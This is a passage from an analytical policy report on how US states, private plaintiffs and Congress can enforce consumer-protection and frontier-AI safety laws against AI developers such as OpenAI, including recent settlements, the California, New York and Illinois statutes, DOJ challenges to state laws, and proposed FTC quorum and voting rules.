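The state cases make a political favor at the FTC less valuable to OpenAI, which would still face penalties and public trials in the states if the commissioners closed their investigation. The cases also give the commissioners a respectable excuse for doing nothing, because they could say the states are already handling the matter.

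### Settlements

The attorneys general are partly building on their success against Meta. In August 2026, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement and stronger protections for children. The agreement ended a trial over teenage addiction to social media and resolved claims by nearly every state. The case concerned Facebook and Instagram, not AI models, but it showed how much money states can obtain by acting together.

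Earlier state settlements about AI were much smaller. In September 2024, Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarizes patients' records for hospitals. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, which Texas considered probably inaccurate. Pieces paid nothing but agreed to explain how it measures accuracy and to warn customers about harmful uses.

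In July 2025, the student lender Earnest Operations paid Massachusetts $2.5 million to settle allegations that its AI lending model put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. Three months earlier, Trump had told federal agencies to stop bringing disparate-impact cases like this one. Massachusetts could still bring it because a President's order does not bind a state attorney general.

### State laws for frontier developers

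Three states have also passed laws specifically for frontier developers. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, protects whistleblowers, and gives companies 15 days to report critical safety incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks. A prosecutor does not have to prove that such a statement affected what consumers bought, which is the hardest thing to prove in an FTC case about safety marketing. But the law covers only catastrophic risks, such as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Many of the 2026 break-ins would probably not qualify, and Bonta did not bring a separate claim under SB 53 in November.

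New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) from The Paypers, a payments news site. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the same time. It will be the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) from the law firm Morrison Foerster.

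These fines are small for a frontier developer. The reports may matter more, because they give state officials a dated record of what a company knew. An FTC chairman who ignored a serious incident would know that California or New York officials had a report on it.

### How the federal government can limit the states

In Executive Order 14365, issued in December 2025, Trump directed the Attorney General to create a group to challenge state AI laws in court. She set up the AI Litigation Task Force on January 9, 2026, in a memo that cited Trump's complaint about "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" (Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026)). The task force cannot cancel a state law by itself. The Justice Department has to sue and persuade a judge to block the law, which can take a long time (JD Supra's *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*).

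The Justice Department has supported at least two lawsuits by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. xAI sued Colorado on April 9, 2026 over its law on algorithmic discrimination, and the department asked to join the case later that month. Its request appeared to be the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*.

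The department argued mainly that Colorado violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintended differences between groups while exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity. It did not rely mainly on the FTC's theory that Section 5 overrides state laws, which EPIC (2026) has urged the FTC to abandon. Colorado later revised the law, which made the case a less useful test of the equal protection argument.

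The second case concerns a Minnesota ban on "nudification" technology, which makes realistic nude images of people from ordinary photographs. The law carries penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI argued that the law restricts free speech, and the Justice Department filed in support of xAI (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). On September 4, a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continues. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the judge relied mainly on xAI's three-month delay in suing and its failure to show irreparable harm. The ruling therefore gives little guidance on the free speech question. xAI appealed the same day.

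Musk's company benefited twice, which looks suspicious, but Trump's order had already singled out Colorado's law. A better test of favoritism would be whether the department helps a company that is out of favor, such as Anthropic, against an equally burdensome state law.

The order also directed the Commerce Department to make states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a $42 billion broadband program, as far as the law allows, and told other agencies to consider similar conditions on their grants. The Supreme Court held in South Dakota v. Dole (1987) that conditions on federal grants must be clear and related to the purpose of the program. A state could argue that Congress never mentioned AI when it approved the broadband money and that chatbot safety has little to do with building broadband networks.

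Only Congress can broadly override state AI laws, and it has been reluctant to do so. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. An attempt to put similar language in the annual defense bill failed that December. The White House published a legislative framework in March 2026, but Congress had not passed a preemption law by early December 2026.

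Blocking state AI laws might not help OpenAI much in its present cases, because the eleven states rely mostly on general laws against deception, unfairness and nuisance, which apply to car dealers as well as AI developers. To stop those suits, Congress would have to exempt AI companies from laws that other businesses must follow.

### What private plaintiffs can obtain

People harmed by an AI product can sue for damages under state law without any official's permission. On October 14, the advocacy group Tech Justice Law and other lawyers filed four such suits against OpenAI in San Francisco. A dozen others had been filed earlier, and the courts have combined many of those into one proceeding. On October 13, a mother and her two children filed a proposed class action in federal court over OpenAI's use of children's data.

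These plaintiffs have to prove that the product caused their own injury, which can be difficult when a person made the final decision. In a suit over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The widow of a man who died in the attack has told a federal court that the First Amendment does not shield the company (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

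A private plaintiff cannot collect the civil penalties that a state can, and may settle in secret. Many customers have also agreed to arbitrate disputes instead of going to court. A state attorney general is not a party to those agreements, so can sue on behalf of customers who are.

In the most ambitious private case, Public Citizen and other nonprofits are asking a court to stop development of the most advanced models. They sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on November 12, 2026, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (November 2026). The nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote the companies' own leaders on the danger to humanity.

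Under the Unfair Competition Law, private plaintiffs can obtain an injunction or get their money back, but not damages. To sue, they must have lost money or property. The California Supreme Court made this requirement easier for nonprofits to meet in 2023, when it ruled that an organization can qualify by spending its own resources to counter a practice that threatens its mission.

The nonprofits may therefore get past the first objection, but they are much less likely to get the remedy they want. To grant it, a judge would have to rule that an entire line of research is an unfair business practice, a decision the judge would probably leave to legislators. A narrower order, such as one requiring secure isolation during hacking tests, is more realistic.

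### Rules on quorums and votes

Congress cannot simply restore the protection that the Supreme Court struck down in *Slaughter*, but it can still change how the FTC makes decisions. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Court has never questioned Congress's power to set general procedures for agencies.

Congress could set the FTC's quorum by law. The National Transportation Safety Board's quorum is in its statute, but the FTC sets its own by rule. If Congress required three commissioners, Ferguson and Meador could not sue OpenAI until the Senate confirmed a third. If it required members of both parties, the President would have to nominate someone outside his own party or leave the FTC unable to act.

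Congress could also require a supermajority of four votes to issue an FTC complaint. No more than three commissioners can belong to the same party, so at least one vote would have to come from outside the majority party. The President could still fire a commissioner who refused, but that would not supply the missing vote. Under this rule, firing Slaughter and Bedoya would have left the FTC unable to bring new cases.

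A commission that can't act on one party's votes alone may deadlock, as the Federal Election Commission often does. It has six seats, of which one party may hold at most three, and it needs four votes for most important decisions. In 2025 it lost its quorum after two Republicans left and Trump fired a Democrat, and it could then neither open investigations nor approve settlements. An FTC with the same rules might take months longer to act on an urgent case, or never act on it.

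Both rules also protect companies only from unwanted cases. They would make it harder for a President to have the FTC sue a political opponent, but easier to protect an ally, because two commissioners could block a complaint. A supermajority rule could therefore make inaction the most common result.

Congress could deal with inaction more directly. It could require the FTC to tell the oversight committees, in confidence, whenever it closes a case that staff recommended bringing, and to record contacts with the White House about individual companies. It could also give the agency a deadline for deciding whether to act on a serious AI incident. A judge could then order the agency to decide, but not to bring the case. These rules would take little of the FTC's time, but the President's lawyers would probably claim that some communications are confidential.

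### Taking powers back

Congress gave the FTC its powers and can reduce them. For example, it could abolish the agency's in-house trials, so that the FTC would have to prove every case to a federal judge. That would remove the President's influence over the verdict, but not over the decision to investigate or sue. Some cases might also take longer in crowded courts.

A more drastic option would be to split up the FTC or move its work to other agencies. But any agency that sues companies on behalf of the United States would answer to the same President, so this would reduce the danger of an abusive case mainly by reducing the number of federal cases overall.

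### The Senate's leverage over nominees

The Senate can act without the President's signature. When Democrats take control in January 2027, they could refuse to confirm any FTC nominee until Trump also names Democrats to the empty seats. Trump could not fill the vacancies with acting officials, as he did at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, because the federal law on temporary appointments excludes members of multi-member commissions. He could make a recess appointment only if the Senate took a long enough break.

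The weakness of this plan is that Ferguson and Meador can keep running the FTC without new colleagues, and can stay after their terms expire until successors take office. Delay would hurt the President much more if the FTC had a statutory quorum. The Senate may also lose its best opportunity if Republicans confirm Mufarrige before January. Even if the Senate bargained successfully for a Democratic commissioner, the President could fire that commissioner the next day.

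### Letting others enforce federal law

Congress could instead let states enforce Section 5, as it has already done for narrower laws, including the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998. States could sue quickly because they would not need the commissioners' votes. The President would also find it hard to stop these suits, because the President cannot fire state attorneys general.

Under the children's privacy law, a state must notify the FTC before suing, and it cannot sue a company while an FTC case against that company is pending. If Congress copied that rule in an AI law, the White House could protect an ally by having the FTC file a weak complaint and let it drag on. A better law would let the state's case proceed alongside the FTC's.

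Congress could also let consumers sue under Section 5, as it has long let them sue under antitrust law, where successful plaintiffs recover three times their losses. Enforcement would then depend less on the FTC acting. Plaintiffs would still need standing in federal court, and companies would face more weak claims, which they might settle to avoid the cost of litigation.

### Why a veto makes change difficult

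Except for the Senate's refusal to confirm nominees, nearly all of these options need a new law. Trump would probably veto a bill that reduced his power, as Gorsuch predicted in *Slaughter* that Presidents generally would. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Democrats would need many Republican votes for that, and they would normally need 60 votes just to pass the bill in the Senate.

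Members of Congress could attach a quorum rule or reporting duty to a spending bill that the President needs. He could still veto the bill, but he would risk a government shutdown. A small procedural change is more likely to pass this way than a reorganization of the FTC.

Democrats could also offer Trump the national standard he wants, which would replace some state AI laws, in return for enforcement by states and private plaintiffs. Congress came close to a similar bargain on privacy in 2022. The American Data Privacy and Protection Act would have overridden many state privacy laws, while letting state attorneys general enforce the federal law and giving individuals a limited right to sue. A House committee approved it 53 to 2, but it never reached a vote of the full House, partly because California's leaders did not want to lose their stronger law. A bargain on AI would meet the same objection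 from California, New York and Illinois.
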